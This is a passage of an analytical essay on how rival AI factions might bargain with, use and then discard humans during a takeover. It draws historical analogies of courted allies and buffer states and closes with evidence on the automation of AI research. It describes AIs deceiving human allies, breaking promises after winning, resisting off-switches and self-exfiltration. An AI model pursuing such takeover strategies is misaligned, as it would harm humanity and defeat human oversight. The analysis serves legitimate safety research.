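These results assume that any majority, however small, can expel the others. At 49.5, 48.5 and 2, A has only about 50.5 percent of the two factions' combined strength. If expelling a partner took 51 percent, A could not expel B. The two factions would then be safe with each other and could expel humans, just as if they were equal. With the same threshold, the AI factions in the three-faction example would also expel humans. In a real war, an attacker would probably want a larger margin than half a percentage point.

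The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone's strength, that strengths stay constant, and that winners do not take over the strength of those they expel. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI factions. For example, if A expected to grow from 49.5 to 51 percent, it could wait and then expel both of the others.

### Who can make the more credible offer

An alliance between humans and an AI faction needs promises from both sides. In 2025, people discussing the *AI 2027* scenario argued about whether AIs plotting a takeover or humans could make more credible offers to other AIs.

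One side thought humans had the advantage because they could make explicit offers backed by courts and contracts. AIs plotting a takeover could not use those courts, and their plans to lie and break the law would give their partners a reason to distrust them. Similarly, revolutionary movements often turn on their own members after weakening the laws that might have protected them. Humans might also need to win over only one AI, which could then expose the rest.

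That AI might accept a small share of resources if it gains little from having more than a certain amount. A few people could then make the offer without needing the rest of humanity to agree.

The other side replied that an AI with unlimited wants would ask for a large share of all future resources, and that humans probably would not offer one even to save themselves. Giving up that much would itself be a serious loss. Humans would also have to work out which AI was telling the truth, and very capable AIs could accuse one another with arguments no human could check. Some evidence would be easy to understand, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself out of its developer's computers, but a careful plotter would choose a plan that is harder to expose.

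AIs might not need to trust one another's promises, because they could arrange for each of them to keep enough power after a takeover to hurt the others if they broke the deal. Humans would have trouble giving an AI similar security without a government's help. A few individuals could not easily grant it legal rights that later governments would be unlikely to revoke, or weapons to defend those rights. They could give it a lot of bitcoin, but that would satisfy only an AI with modest wants.

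Human courts can make a human promise to an AI more credible, at least while humans run the courts. They do much less to secure the AI's promise in return, because the AI would have to keep it after winning. Humans would therefore need the power to disable something the AI values if it broke its promise. The Forethought essay proposes an arrangement of this kind, in which allied countries would have the means to disable American data centres.

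An AI might refuse to give humans an off-switch to guarantee its promises. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* points out that accepting an off-switch makes an AI weaker, so a bargain over the switch is itself a bargain over power. A faction at war might still accept one if it would otherwise lose, provided its rival could not use the switch too. Humans would have to keep the switch working after the war, when the winner could move its software to other computers or build new ones.

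### Legal rights for AIs

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property. An AI that could keep what it earned would have a reason to go on trading with humans instead of attacking them. Their argument does not cover the most capable AIs, which may not need anything from humans.

Suppose trade with humans is worth 5 a year to an AI, and it could instead seize everything humans own for a one-time gain of 50. If the AI discounts the future by 5 percent a year, trade that continues forever is worth 105 to it, counting this year's, so it keeps trading. But if the value of the trade falls by 10 percent each year as the AI learns to do without people, it is worth only 35 in total. An AI that foresees this decline would seize everything now, while the trade is still worth 5 a year.

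Mohseni objects to the proposal on similar grounds. As an AI becomes independent of humans, its gain from trading with them goes to zero, and legal rights cannot restore that gain. Institutions could still protect humans by ensuring that the AI would lose a lot if it attacked them, but only while that loss stays large relative to what the AI can produce.

Laws might also continue to bind the AI after humans had lost the power to enforce them, but something else would then have to enforce them. Mohseni argues that this would be either another AI, whose goodwill humans would depend on, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

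Legal rights may therefore work best for AIs that are roughly as capable as people and still depend on them. They could also make human promises to an AI more reliable, since property it can own and defend in court is a more secure reward than a favour its human allies may forget. But property would also give the AI power, because it could spend its earnings on computers and become independent sooner.

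### Binding an AI early

A promise from an AI might hold even if humans cannot enforce it later, provided they get it built into the AI, or into the chips it runs on, while they can still halt the transition. Mohseni recommends building such commitment devices early because they have to bind an AI that may later become clever enough to get around them. Humans who wait will also have to negotiate the terms with a stronger AI.

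Humans cannot avoid either difficulty entirely by starting early, because they would have to design restrictions for an AI more capable than any they had been able to test. An AI faction has most reason to accept restrictions during a close war, when it urgently needs human help, but humans would then have little time to design and check them. The faction may also refuse any device that would slow it down in the fighting.

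Another approach is to slow changes in the balance of power. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* proposes limits on how fast AI capabilities can improve. With slower growth, the two sides could adjust their agreement in small steps, and neither would have to trust a promise for very long. A swing ally could similarly give its help in stages and collect a payment at each one. This would protect it until the last stage, when a faction that had already received most of the help it needed could refuse to pay for the rest and take back any land or money it had already paid.

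Rival factions would have trouble agreeing to grow slowly, because each would have to trust the other to respect the limit. If each held 49 percent, a gain of two points would be enough to win.

### Reputation among AIs

An AI might keep its promise to humans because other AIs are watching. In *Eigenism*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) argues that AIs will depend on one another to run shared infrastructure and carry out complex tasks. An AI that discards its human partners when they become weak shows that it keeps its commitments only while the balance of power favours keeping them. Other AIs should then expect the same treatment. The AI would also set a precedent that newer systems could use against it when they overtake it. Hendrycks accepts that reputation alone is rarely enough to prevent betrayal.

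Reputation gives a winning faction a reason to keep its promises to humans only if it still has to deal with others who would know it broke them. If there were only two AI factions and one destroyed the other, the winner would have no peers whose trust it could lose. It would have to worry only about its own successors, and it might control how they were built. With five or six factions, the winner could lose future allies by breaking a promise to humans.

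Those other factions would also have to see the betrayal as a threat to themselves. *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence*, Henry's study of American alliances in Asia, rejects the common assumption that abandoning one ally necessarily damages relations with the others. Allies who mainly fear being drawn into a war may welcome the decision and even encourage it. Similarly, AIs that wanted the resources promised to humans might be glad to see the promise broken, especially if they expected a share.

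States also sign alliances with partners they have reason to distrust, and Narang and LeVeck try to explain why in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*. A bad reputation evidently does not exclude a state from all alliances, although it may harm the state in other ways.

Hendrycks also describes a protection that does not depend on promises. Individual AIs with long shared histories with particular people might value those people as part of their own identity and defend them against other AIs. He warns that systems serving hundreds of millions of users in the same way would not form such ties. Nobody knows whether highly capable AIs would reason about identity as he proposes, and a company would have to build them that way before a conflict began.

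### How often states honour alliances

Political scientists have measured how often states keep their promises to allies. Early studies, in the 1980s, found that states joined their allies in war only about a quarter of the time. But *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), by Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues, found that states honoured 74.5 percent of their alliances in wars from 1816 to 1945.

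The two figures differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Early researchers checked whether a state had fought alongside its ally, whatever the treaty said. But many treaties require only consultation or neutrality, and others apply only to particular enemies or regions. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) gives the example of the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, whose members included the United States and Pakistan. The American commitment covered only communist aggression, so the treaty did not require the United States to defend Pakistan in its 1971 war with India. Leeds and colleagues counted an alliance as broken only if the treaty applied and a member failed to do what it required.

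Berkemeier and Fuhrmann used the same approach for the longer period from 1816 to 2003 and found that states fulfilled their alliance commitments 50 percent of the time. The rate was 41 percent for treaties that promised to defend an ally under attack. Their data contain no case of the United States fulfilling an alliance commitment after 1945.

Storm thinks these later figures make alliances look less reliable than they are. They include only alliances tested by a war between states, and such wars have been relatively rare since 1945. Alliances that deterred an attack are left out. An ally also has to join the war to be counted as reliable, so military help short of that is ignored. Storm's example is the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, in which the United States took military measures to support Taiwan but did not go to war with China.

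*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* uses updated data covering about two hundred years and estimates that members fulfilled about two thirds of alliances when war came. This more recent estimate lies between the others. Reliability was lower after the Second World War, especially in alliances with more than two members, but a few closely related cases account for the decline.

Even a rate of two thirds is not a good estimate of the chance that an AI faction would keep its word to humans. These treaties mostly concern help during a war, whereas humans would need the winner to keep sharing resources afterwards. States that break a treaty also usually have to live with their former ally, and with other states that may remember the betrayal.

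Why states break treaties is probably more informative than how often they do. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) links violations to changes in a state's power or policymaking process since it signed. An AI faction that had just defeated its only serious rival would have gone through an extreme change in power. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* also gives more weight to a state's strategic situation and its opportunities to back out than to whether it is a democracy.

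Weaker allies seem to understand that promises to defend them may not hold. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, President Biden pledged to defend every inch of NATO territory. Poland, a NATO member, still raised its military budget by 60 percent and asked to host American nuclear weapons.

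## Peoples, small states and hired soldiers courted by rival powers

Alliance treaties usually cover a single war, but some peoples and armies stood between stronger rivals for decades or centuries. Their histories show what those rivals gave them for their help and what happened once no one needed it.

### The Haudenosaunee between two empires

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, were a confederacy of five native nations, and later six, in what is now New York State. Their land separated New France from the British colonies of New York and Pennsylvania. In 1701 they made peace at Montreal with the French and dozens of native nations. They promised to stay neutral in wars between France and England, and kept their older alliance with the English.

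Both empires wanted Haudenosaunee fighters and scouts, or at least their neutrality. According to the New York State Museum's *Peter Wraxall*, neither empire could succeed without winning over the Haudenosaunee. Both gave them guns, gunpowder, cloth and other gifts, and neither could safely stop while the other continued.

The competition ended in September 1760, when France surrendered Canada. *To Keep Them in Proper Subjection* (Farrell, 1985) describes how Jeffrey Amherst, the British commander in North America, then cut the gifts to the native nations and restricted their supplies of guns, powder and liquor. Amherst reasoned that the French could no longer supply them and that "whatever power does that must have them in subjection". His commander at Detroit thought the restrictions so dangerous that he hid them from his interpreters. Amherst also insisted on a fort in Huron country without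 consulting the Huron, and supported a British settlement on 10,000 acres of Seneca land at Niagara.

Many native people concluded that the British were preparing to destroy them. Our American Revolution's *Pontiac's Rebellion* explains that they also feared nothing could now check British expansion. In the spring of 1763 an alliance of nations that included many of the Seneca went to war. They destroyed nine British forts, killed or captured hundreds of people and besieged Detroit. Amherst went home that autumn, and his successors resumed giving gifts.

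In 1760 Amherst wrote that native people would never be of much value to Britain but could do it a lot of harm. The war proved him right about the harm, and through it the native nations regained some of what they had lost when France left. The government in London also showed some restraint, cancelling the Niagara settlement because the king had promised to protect native land.

During the American Revolution, two rival powers again courted the Haudenosaunee. All six nations first tried to stay neutral. Later, most Mohawk, Onondaga, Cayuga and Seneca fighters joined Britain, while most Oneida and Tuscarora fighters joined the United States. In 1777, members of the confederacy fought one another at the Battle of Oriskany.

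Britain's peace treaty of 1783 recognised American territory as far as the Mississippi but gave native nations no rights there (National Library of Medicine, *The Peace of Paris ignores Native peoples' rights*). The Mohawk leader Joseph Brant went to Quebec to ask whether Britain had really left out its allies. He reminded Governor Frederick Haldimand in a 1783 message that the Haudenosaunee had helped Britain conquer Canada and that Britain had promised to defend their land. *The American Revolution in Indian Country* (Calloway, 1995) describes similar disbelief elsewhere, including a Creek chief who dismissed reports of the treaty as a lie.

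In 1784 American commissioners dictated terms to the Haudenosaunee at Fort Stanwix. The National Park Service's *Treaty and Land Transaction of 1784* explains that the commissioners wrongly treated the four nations that had sided with Britain as defeated enemies. The Haudenosaunee were also authorized to negotiate for eleven other nations, but the commissioners refused to deal with such a large bloc. They took hostages and demanded land in the west. In return, the United States promised to protect a reserve for all six nations. By 1796 most of that reserve was gone, including most of the land of the Oneida, who had fought on the American side.

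The Haudenosaunee did somewhat better where a stronger power still had a use for them. Britain gave Brant's followers land on the Grand River in what is now Ontario, fairly close to the new American border. In 1794, when the United States was fighting native nations in Ohio and wanted the Haudenosaunee to stay out, it returned about 1,600 square miles to them, according to DocsTeach's *Treaty of Fort Stanwix*.

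### The Iraqi Kurds and a border settlement

In the early 1970s Kurdish fighters under Mustafa Barzani controlled much of the mountains of northern Iraq. They could tie down a large part of the Iraqi army, which made them useful to Iran, Iraq's rival. The Iraqi government wanted peace and in 1970 promised the Kurds autonomy within four years. Iran gave the Kurds weapons, money and eventually artillery support. The United States and Israel also helped, and American backing made Barzani more willing to trust the Shah of Iran.

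Iraq offered the Kurds limited autonomy in 1974, but Barzani rejected it and the war resumed. On 6 March 1975 Iran and Iraq settled their dispute at a meeting in Algiers. Iraq accepted a border down the middle of the main channel of the Shatt al-Arab, the river that divides the two countries near the Persian Gulf, and Iran stopped helping the Kurds. The rebellion collapsed within weeks, and more than 100,000 Kurds fled to Iran.

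A congressional committee led by Otis Pike later found that Iran and the United States had wanted the war to keep draining Iraq but had not wanted the Kurds to win, and had not told the Kurds so. A patron with this aim gives its ally enough help to keep fighting but too little to become independent of the patron.

The settlement also resembles the earlier example in which one AI uses an offer of human help to get better terms from its rival. Iraq conceded a river border to Iran in return for an end to Iranian support for the Kurds, and Iran kept the whole gain. The Kurds had also passed up a real chance to accept Iraq's offer while Iraq still feared them.

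After Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, Iran again armed Iraqi Kurds. In 1988, as the war was ending, Iraqi forces killed tens of thousands of Kurds, most of them civilians. A weak party that helps one rival may have to live with the other after the fighting stops.

### Italy's two offers

Italy was much stronger than the Kurds or the Haudenosaunee, though weaker than the main powers in the First World War. It was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary, but the treaty covered only defensive wars, and in August 1914 Italy declared itself neutral. Over the next nine months it negotiated with both sides.

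Austria-Hungary needed only Italian neutrality. Under German pressure it gradually raised its offer, which by May 1915 included the Italian-speaking part of Tyrol, some land on the Isonzo river and self-government for Trieste. Britain, France and Russia wanted Italy to fight. In the secret Treaty of London of April 1915, they promised it all of Tyrol south of the Brenner Pass, Trieste, Istria, part of the Dalmatian coast and a share of any colonial gains. Italy declared war on Austria-Hungary the following month.

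Austria-Hungary had to offer Italy some of its own land, while its enemies could promise Italy land that belonged to other countries. Rival AI factions might find it similarly easy to promise humans a share of the other side's resources. But Italy could get that land only if its new allies won, and it lost about 600,000 soldiers helping them do so.

At the peace conference in 1919, Italy received South Tyrol, and it kept Trieste and Istria under a border agreement with Yugoslavia the next year. It got very little of Dalmatia, though its troops had occupied parts of it, and it did not get the colonies it wanted. President Woodrow Wilson opposed giving Italy areas with Slavic majorities, and the United States had never signed the Treaty of London. Britain and France no longer needed the Italian army enough to insist on every promise they had made.

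Italy got more land than Austria-Hungary had offered for its neutrality, although Italian nationalists called the peace settlement a "mutilated victory". It received the largest reward of the courted parties discussed here and, unlike the Kurds after 1975, still had its own army after the war.

### Siam between Britain and France

Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and Malaya on one side and French Indochina on the other. It kept French forces away from the frontier of British India, and Britain had a near-monopoly on its trade. *The Anglo-French Declaration of January 1896 and the Independence of Siam* (Jeshurun, 1970) uses British and French records to trace how the two empires decided Siam's future.

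In late 1892 the Siamese offered not to give up any land without British approval if Britain would protect them from annexation. Britain refused, partly because it feared the French reaction. When France demanded the land east of the Mekong, British officials advised the Siamese to surrender it "and save the rest". French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok in July 1893, and Britain turned down a Siamese request for naval help. Siam gave up all its claims east of the Mekong in the *Treaty and Convention between France and Siam*, signed that October.

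Britain gave protection only where its own interests were at stake. It did threaten war when it thought that France was about to take Battambang and Siamreap, two provinces in what is now Cambodia, because that would have brought France close to Bangkok and endangered British trade.

The Siamese had more success when they seemed ready to turn to France. In July 1894 the British representative in Bangkok reported rumours that a Siamese prince was negotiating for a French protectorate. Officials in London suspected that the Siamese foreign ministry was feeding the representative alarming stories, but the report still worried Lord Kimberley, the foreign secretary. According to Jeshurun, "thinly disguised threats" from the Siamese helped persuade Kimberley to adopt a firmer plan. In March 1895 he had 130 Gurkha soldiers occupy a small town on the upper Mekong. He meant to withdraw them if France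 promised to guarantee Siam's independence jointly with Britain.

His government fell before he could complete the deal, and his successor, Lord Salisbury, accepted a narrower one. An American dispatch, *Mr. Eustis to Mr. Olney*, contains the text of the declaration that Britain and France signed on 15 January 1896. Each promised not to send forces into Siam's central river basins without the other's consent. Neither could obtain privileges there that were not open to both, or help a third power do what the two had agreed not to do.

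The declaration did not protect the rest of the kingdom. In a dispatch to his ambassador in Paris, *The Marquess of Salisbury to the Marquess of Dufferin and Ava*, Salisbury wrote that Britain had chosen the area that affected its commercial interests, and that Siam's title to its other land was as good as before. But Britain and France had negotiated without Siam, and Salisbury and the French ambassador privately agreed not to encourage their subjects in the Siamese regions next to the other's colonies.

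Once Britain had settled with France, Siam could no longer use British subjects to keep the French out. In February 1896 the Siamese advertised in English newspapers for Englishmen to work as officials in eastern Siam, near the French, but the Foreign Office told them that it would not allow British subjects to take those jobs.

In the *Declaration between the United Kingdom and France concerning Siam* (1904), the two powers confirmed the arrangement and recognised British influence west of the central basin and French influence east of it. Siam gave up about 40 percent of its territory between 1893 and 1909, according to Hopper's *Why Thailand was never colonized*.

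Hopper thinks Siam kept its core territory because its kings took away Europe's excuses for conquest. They reformed the courts, built schools, mapped the borders, gradually abolished slavery and presented themselves as the equals of European monarchs. *Survival through Reforms* (2025) also credits reform, along with a central location that gave Siam time to prepare. The reforms may have made it easier for Britain and France to leave Siam alone. But the diplomatic records suggest the boundaries of the protected area depended mainly on what each empire feared the other might gain.

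### How buffer states usually fare

Siam did better than most countries in its position. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely than other states to lose their independence, after accounting for each state's power and alliances.

Her explanation is a commitment problem between the two rivals. Each worries that the other will conquer the country between them and become stronger. Neither can credibly promise to leave it alone, so each has a reason to take it first. Her later book, *State Death*, finds exceptions where the neighbours have limited resources or limited incentives to invade. The 1896 declaration arguably limited the incentive to invade central Siam, because an invasion would have broken an agreement that both empires wanted to keep.

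In the chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) in *How States Die*, Lemke tests Fazal's conclusion on a larger group that includes territories with state-like governments but no diplomatic recognition. He finds strong support for it and adds that buffer states are more likely to lose wars. He finds no support for the alternative explanation that territorial disputes both create buffer states and destroy them. Fazal and Lemke both find little or no connection between a state's strength and its survival.

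A good position in a voting game can therefore be dangerous in a war. A council member can sell its vote, but rivals can't seize it the way they can seize land. If humans offered an AI faction their willing cooperation, a rival might not gain much by capturing them, but if they offered a chip factory or a power station, each faction would have a reason to capture it before the other did.

Fazal also finds that violent state death almost disappeared after 1945, and she attributes much of the change to new norms against conquest. This is encouraging for small states today, but it is weaker evidence of how AI factions would behave, since they might not share those norms.

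The book *Resilient Statehood* gives a more hopeful account of weak countries, examining how Afghanistan, Bhutan, Ethiopia, Iran, Japan, Mongolia, Nepal and Thailand kept their independence over the long term. The book's editors, interviewed in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), credit diplomacy, well-chosen concessions, social cohesion, resistance and reform rather than favourable geography. The chapter *Why Some Nations Remained Independent* (2026) also questions how much buffer status can explain their independence.

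But all eight countries survived, so their cases can't show how often these strategies fail. King Mindon of Burma built telegraph lines, railways and modern schools, but Britain annexed what remained of his kingdom in 1885, a few years after his death. Jin (2025), in *Chosŏn Korea and Thailand's Entangled History*, describes Korea's failed attempt to become a neutral country between the great powers. Japan annexed it in 1910. Fazal and Lemke compare states that died with states that survived, so their results are a better guide to the odds. Those results don't rule out that skilful diplomacy helped some buffer states.

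### Swiss soldiers for sale

Courted peoples often mattered because of where they lived. Hired soldiers sell a skill, which an employer may learn to do without.

In the late fifteenth century the Swiss had some of the best infantry in Europe. Their large squares of pikemen could stop armoured cavalry and overrun other infantry. The kings of France, the dukes of Milan, the popes and the Habsburgs all hired them. Besides paying the soldiers, foreign rulers paid pensions to the governments and leading men of the cantons, the small states that made up the Swiss Confederation.

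The rivals sometimes hired soldiers from the same Swiss cantons. At Novara in 1500, the Duke of Milan and the King of France both had Swiss troops. The duke's Swiss refused to fight the king's, and the French captured the duke. This was an obvious weakness of hiring soldiers who had more in common with the other side's troops than with their own paymaster.

The Swiss also fought for themselves. They controlled Milan for a few years until France defeated them at Marignano in 1515. The French king still preferred to have them supply him with soldiers, and in 1516 he agreed to pay them 700,000 gold crowns and leave them most of their conquests south of the Alps. An alliance in 1521 then gave France a regular right to recruit thousands of Swiss soldiers.

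By then the Swiss had competitors. The Habsburg ruler Maximilian had been training German pikemen in the Swiss style since the 1480s, and gunpowder weapons had made pike charges much deadlier for the attackers. The Swiss lost their military advantage, but foreign rulers kept hiring them for another three centuries because they learned to fight with newer weapons and remained reliable, professional troops.

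Large national armies gradually reduced the demand for hired soldiers. France dismissed its Swiss regiments in 1792, during the Revolution, and disbanded its last ones in 1830. The Swiss were also losing interest in the trade. Their 1848 constitution banned new contracts to supply troops to foreign states, and an 1859 law banned most remaining foreign service, with the pope's guard as the famous exception.

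Switzerland outlived the mercenary trade because its soldiers had a home to return to. The cantons governed themselves, hired out soldiers to several powers and could usually recall them in an emergency, so no single employer could destroy the cantons by ceasing to need their soldiers.

### Guards who chose the ruler

The Praetorian Guard protected the Roman emperor and was the strongest armed force in the city of Rome. Emperors paid it well and usually gave it a large bonus when they took power. In March 193 a group of guardsmen killed the emperor Pertinax, who had ruled for less than three months and had tried to impose discipline on the Guard.

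According to the historian Cassius Dio, who was a senator at the time, the guard then auctioned the throne. Two men bid against each other at its camp, and Didius Julianus won with 25,000 sesterces per guardsman against his rival's 20,000. He had not bought the support of the much larger armies on the frontiers, and three of their commanders soon claimed the throne.

One of them, Septimius Severus, marched on Rome from the Danube. The guard abandoned Julianus, and the Senate had him put to death after a reign of 66 days. Severus ordered the guardsmen to meet him unarmed, surrounded them with his own soldiers and dismissed them all. He then formed a new and larger guard from his legions.

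The old guard had been a kingmaker only while no stronger army was near. Its members had also shown Severus that they would kill an emperor who displeased them. A winner may well want to get rid of kingmakers because they have been decisive before.

The Janissaries kept a similar position for much longer. They began in the fourteenth century as an infantry corps of the Ottoman sultans, who long filled it by taking boys from Christian families. They guarded the sultan, fought his wars and received a bonus when a new one took the throne. Factions at court sought their support, and Janissary revolts helped remove several sultans.

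The Janissaries understood the danger of being replaced. In 1622 they overthrew the sultan Osman II, partly because of rumours that he planned to recruit a different army. Rebels then murdered him. In the 1790s Selim III created a force with European training and weapons. Janissaries and their allies rebelled in 1807, forced him to disband it and removed him from the throne.

Mahmud II, who became sultan in 1808, prepared more carefully. Over 18 years he put loyal officers in important posts, strengthened the artillery and won the support of senior religious leaders. In 1826 he announced a new drilled force. When the Janissaries rebelled in June, his artillery fired on their barracks. Government forces killed thousands of them, and the sultan abolished the corps. The new army was still small and inexperienced when Russia attacked in 1828, so Mahmud had accepted a dangerous period of weakness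 to get rid of the Janissaries.

For about two centuries the Janissaries had used their power to stop sultans from replacing them. Humans with a similar veto over AI development could try to do the same. But each sultan learned from the Janissaries' resistance that he would have to replace them secretly or all at once, and that resistance left Mahmud little reason to spare those who remained.

### When the rivalry ends and when the service does

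These weak parties lost leverage in two main ways. The Haudenosaunee in 1760, Siam in 1896 and the Kurds in 1975 lost it when the rivals stopped competing, because one side won or the two sides settled. The old Praetorian Guard and the Janissaries lost their positions because the ruler had other soldiers who could do their job.

Leverage lost when a rivalry ends can return if a new one begins. Rival powers courted the Haudenosaunee again in 1775 and the Kurds again in 1980. But a new rivalry doesn't restore a group's leverage if the powers have replaced what it supplied, because neither side needs it anymore. Peace between AI factions might be temporary, but AI systems that had learned to do everything humans do would probably keep those abilities.

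Rival powers can also hide a deal with each other more easily than they can hide a replacement for their ally. Britain and France negotiated over Siam for years while telling it very little, and Barzani had no say in the meeting at Algiers. But someone has to train a replacement, equip it and give it work, and the Janissaries could watch Selim's new soldiers drilling. Humans may similarly find it easier to see AI systems taking over their work than to notice rival AIs reaching a private agreement.

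These cases are famous partly because they ended dramatically, so they probably exaggerate how suddenly a courted party loses everything. Switzerland and Italy did reasonably well, and both had territory, a government and soldiers that did not depend on a single patron.

### The colonial analogy

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people could live among far more capable robots much as retirees live in a foreign country. People would have few skills to offer but could live well if the robots respected their property under the same laws that kept the peace among the robots. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* quotes this idea and objects that AIs might combine their goals and become a single agent. They would then need no laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans would have no shared legal system to benefit from.

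A commenter in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, an online discussion of another Hanson essay, makes a similar objection from colonial history. Europeans fought one another constantly, yet they divided much of Africa, Asia and the Americas among themselves and often excluded their native allies from the agreements. The commenter imagines a Native American who advises his people to sign treaties and rely on the balance of power in Europe, and concludes that this advice would have been disastrously wrong.

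The commenter expects AI factions to treat humans the same way. Each would recruit human supporters, often by deceiving them, and would drop them once the AIs resolved their conflict. Humans might become a burden before then, because a faction could fight more freely if it didn't have to avoid harming them.

The peace of 1783, the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 and the 1896 declaration on Siam all support the analogy. At Berlin, European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory without any African ruler taking part. Being useful in a war between empires did not reliably earn a place in the negotiations that ended it.

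There were exceptions. In 1814, during talks to end another war with the United States, Britain demanded a separate territory for its native allies. It dropped that demand, but the Treaty of Ghent required the United States to restore the rights and possessions that native nations had held in 1811. The United States largely ignored this clause, and Britain did not enforce it. The Tlaxcalans of central Mexico, who supplied a large part of the army with which Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec capital in 1521, did better. They kept their own local government and some privileges under Spanish rule for centuries.

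A sceptic in the same discussion doubts that AIs would naturally unite against humans. The commenter had compared humans to horses, which lost out to a species better at cooperating. The sceptic replies that horses did not build humans and humans did not start out working for particular horses, whereas AIs will begin inside human society, working for particular people.

The commenter answers with an imaginary island called Atlantis. High cliffs protect it from invasion, so the Europeans who find it in 1500 can land only with permission. The Atlanteans hire them as labourers, craftsmen and managers. Atlantean law lets people use European machines and weapons but forbids them to learn how these work. By 1800 there are 100 Europeans for every Atlantean, and Europeans run nearly the whole economy. The commenter thinks the Atlanteans would lose control long before then, even though they invited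 the Europeans in and set the terms.

The island is a better comparison than a colony for AI systems that begin as workers. But its Europeans arrive with their own loyalties, whereas AI developers have some influence over their systems' goals. The commenter accepts that building the AIs gives humans a huge advantage, provided humans learn to align the AIs or limit their abilities. The story therefore illustrates what could happen if alignment failed, but it isn't evidence that alignment will fail.

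The ban on learning points to an important difference from real colonies. Native peoples could learn to use European weapons, and some learned to make and repair them. Siam hired foreign advisers, and Japan industrialised quickly enough to become an empire itself. Humans might not be able to catch up with far more capable AIs this way, because the AIs' advantage would be in the ability to learn and invent.

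Learning to use a weapon without learning to supply it was often not enough. The Haudenosaunee used muskets skilfully but still depended on Europeans for gunpowder, which is why Amherst's restrictions worried his officers so much. Humans who fought with weapons that an AI faction designed and maintained would have the same problem, since their ally could weaken them after the war simply by cutting off supplies.

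Belonging to the same species also helped some weak allies. William Johnson, the British official who urged Amherst not to end the gifts abruptly, had children with Molly Brant, Joseph Brant's sister. Europeans could marry into native families, convert native people to their religion and feel guilty about breaking promises to them. This gave weak allies some advocates on the stronger side, but it did not prevent conquest. Humans might have no such advocates within an AI faction that has no human owners.

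Shared needs also caused conflict. Settlers wanted Haudenosaunee land because they could farm it, and Europeans brought diseases, including smallpox, that killed a large part of the native population. AI systems don't need farmland or carry these diseases, but they could still compete with humans for land because they would need energy, materials and places to put machines.

AI factions might also need humans for much less time than Europeans needed native people, because AI systems can copy themselves as fast as they can get computers to run on. New France had only about 15,000 colonists in 1701 and could not have defended its territory without native allies. The population of the British colonies grew from roughly 250,000 in 1700 to more than 1.5 million in 1760, which was very fast for the time, but the Haudenosaunee still had almost 60 years between the peace at Montreal and the fall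 of New France to use their position.

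## What AI factions need from human workers, owners and voters, and how fast it shrinks

The Janissaries lost their position because the sultan found other soldiers. AI factions could likewise find substitutes for what humans now supply, including research and engineering, legal ownership, political permission, and physical work in chip plants, power stations and data centres. AI is replacing these at very different speeds.

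### Physical work and legal ownership

People help make the chips that AI systems run on, wire and repair the data centres, and operate the power stations. No AI could yet keep all of this going by itself. A data centre might run unattended for days, but parts fail, and over several years a faction without technicians, chip engineers or grid operators would lose most of its computing power. Its independence from humans, θ, therefore depends on how long they are absent, and today it might be close to 1 for an absence of an hour and close to 0 for an absence of a decade.

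*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives a reason to expect physical work to be slow to automate. Some tasks that people find effortless, such as walking over uneven ground, take a machine a great deal of computation, whereas adding a column of numbers takes almost none. Robots that could build chip plants, power stations and more robots would end AI factions' dependence on human workers for physical work. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) concludes that if machines could reproduce themselves like this, economic growth would rise dramatically and labour's share of income would fall.

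Legal ownership is easier to get. Courts do not treat an AI as an owner, so a faction needs a person, company or government to hold its bank accounts, land and data centres. Factions with human owners already have such a holder, and any other faction would need only one willing partner. It would probably not have to pay much, because many could offer the same service.

### How far AI has taken over AI research

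The best evidence on how much human work AI has replaced comes from AI research. Between August and October 2026, staff of the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

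Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

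Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further in the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

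In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimates that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers about ten times as fast. A model's abilities depend on the computing power used in training and the quality of the training methods. AI assistance improves only the methods, so they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, researchers' speed must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as research speeds up, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

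A tenfold speed-up measures how much faster researchers work with AI than without it. It doesn't show that AI could do nine tenths of the research alone, because that depends on θ, which compares AI that has researchers with AI that doesn't. If people still make one decision a week that no AI can make well, research might stall without them, however fast they now work. Sending the researchers home for a month and measuring how much the models improved would test θ directly.

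People may not stay necessary for long. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to doing all of it by the end of that year. An AI faction might then still need people to maintain its power supply, but not to improve its software.

### Why growth alone does not settle the human share

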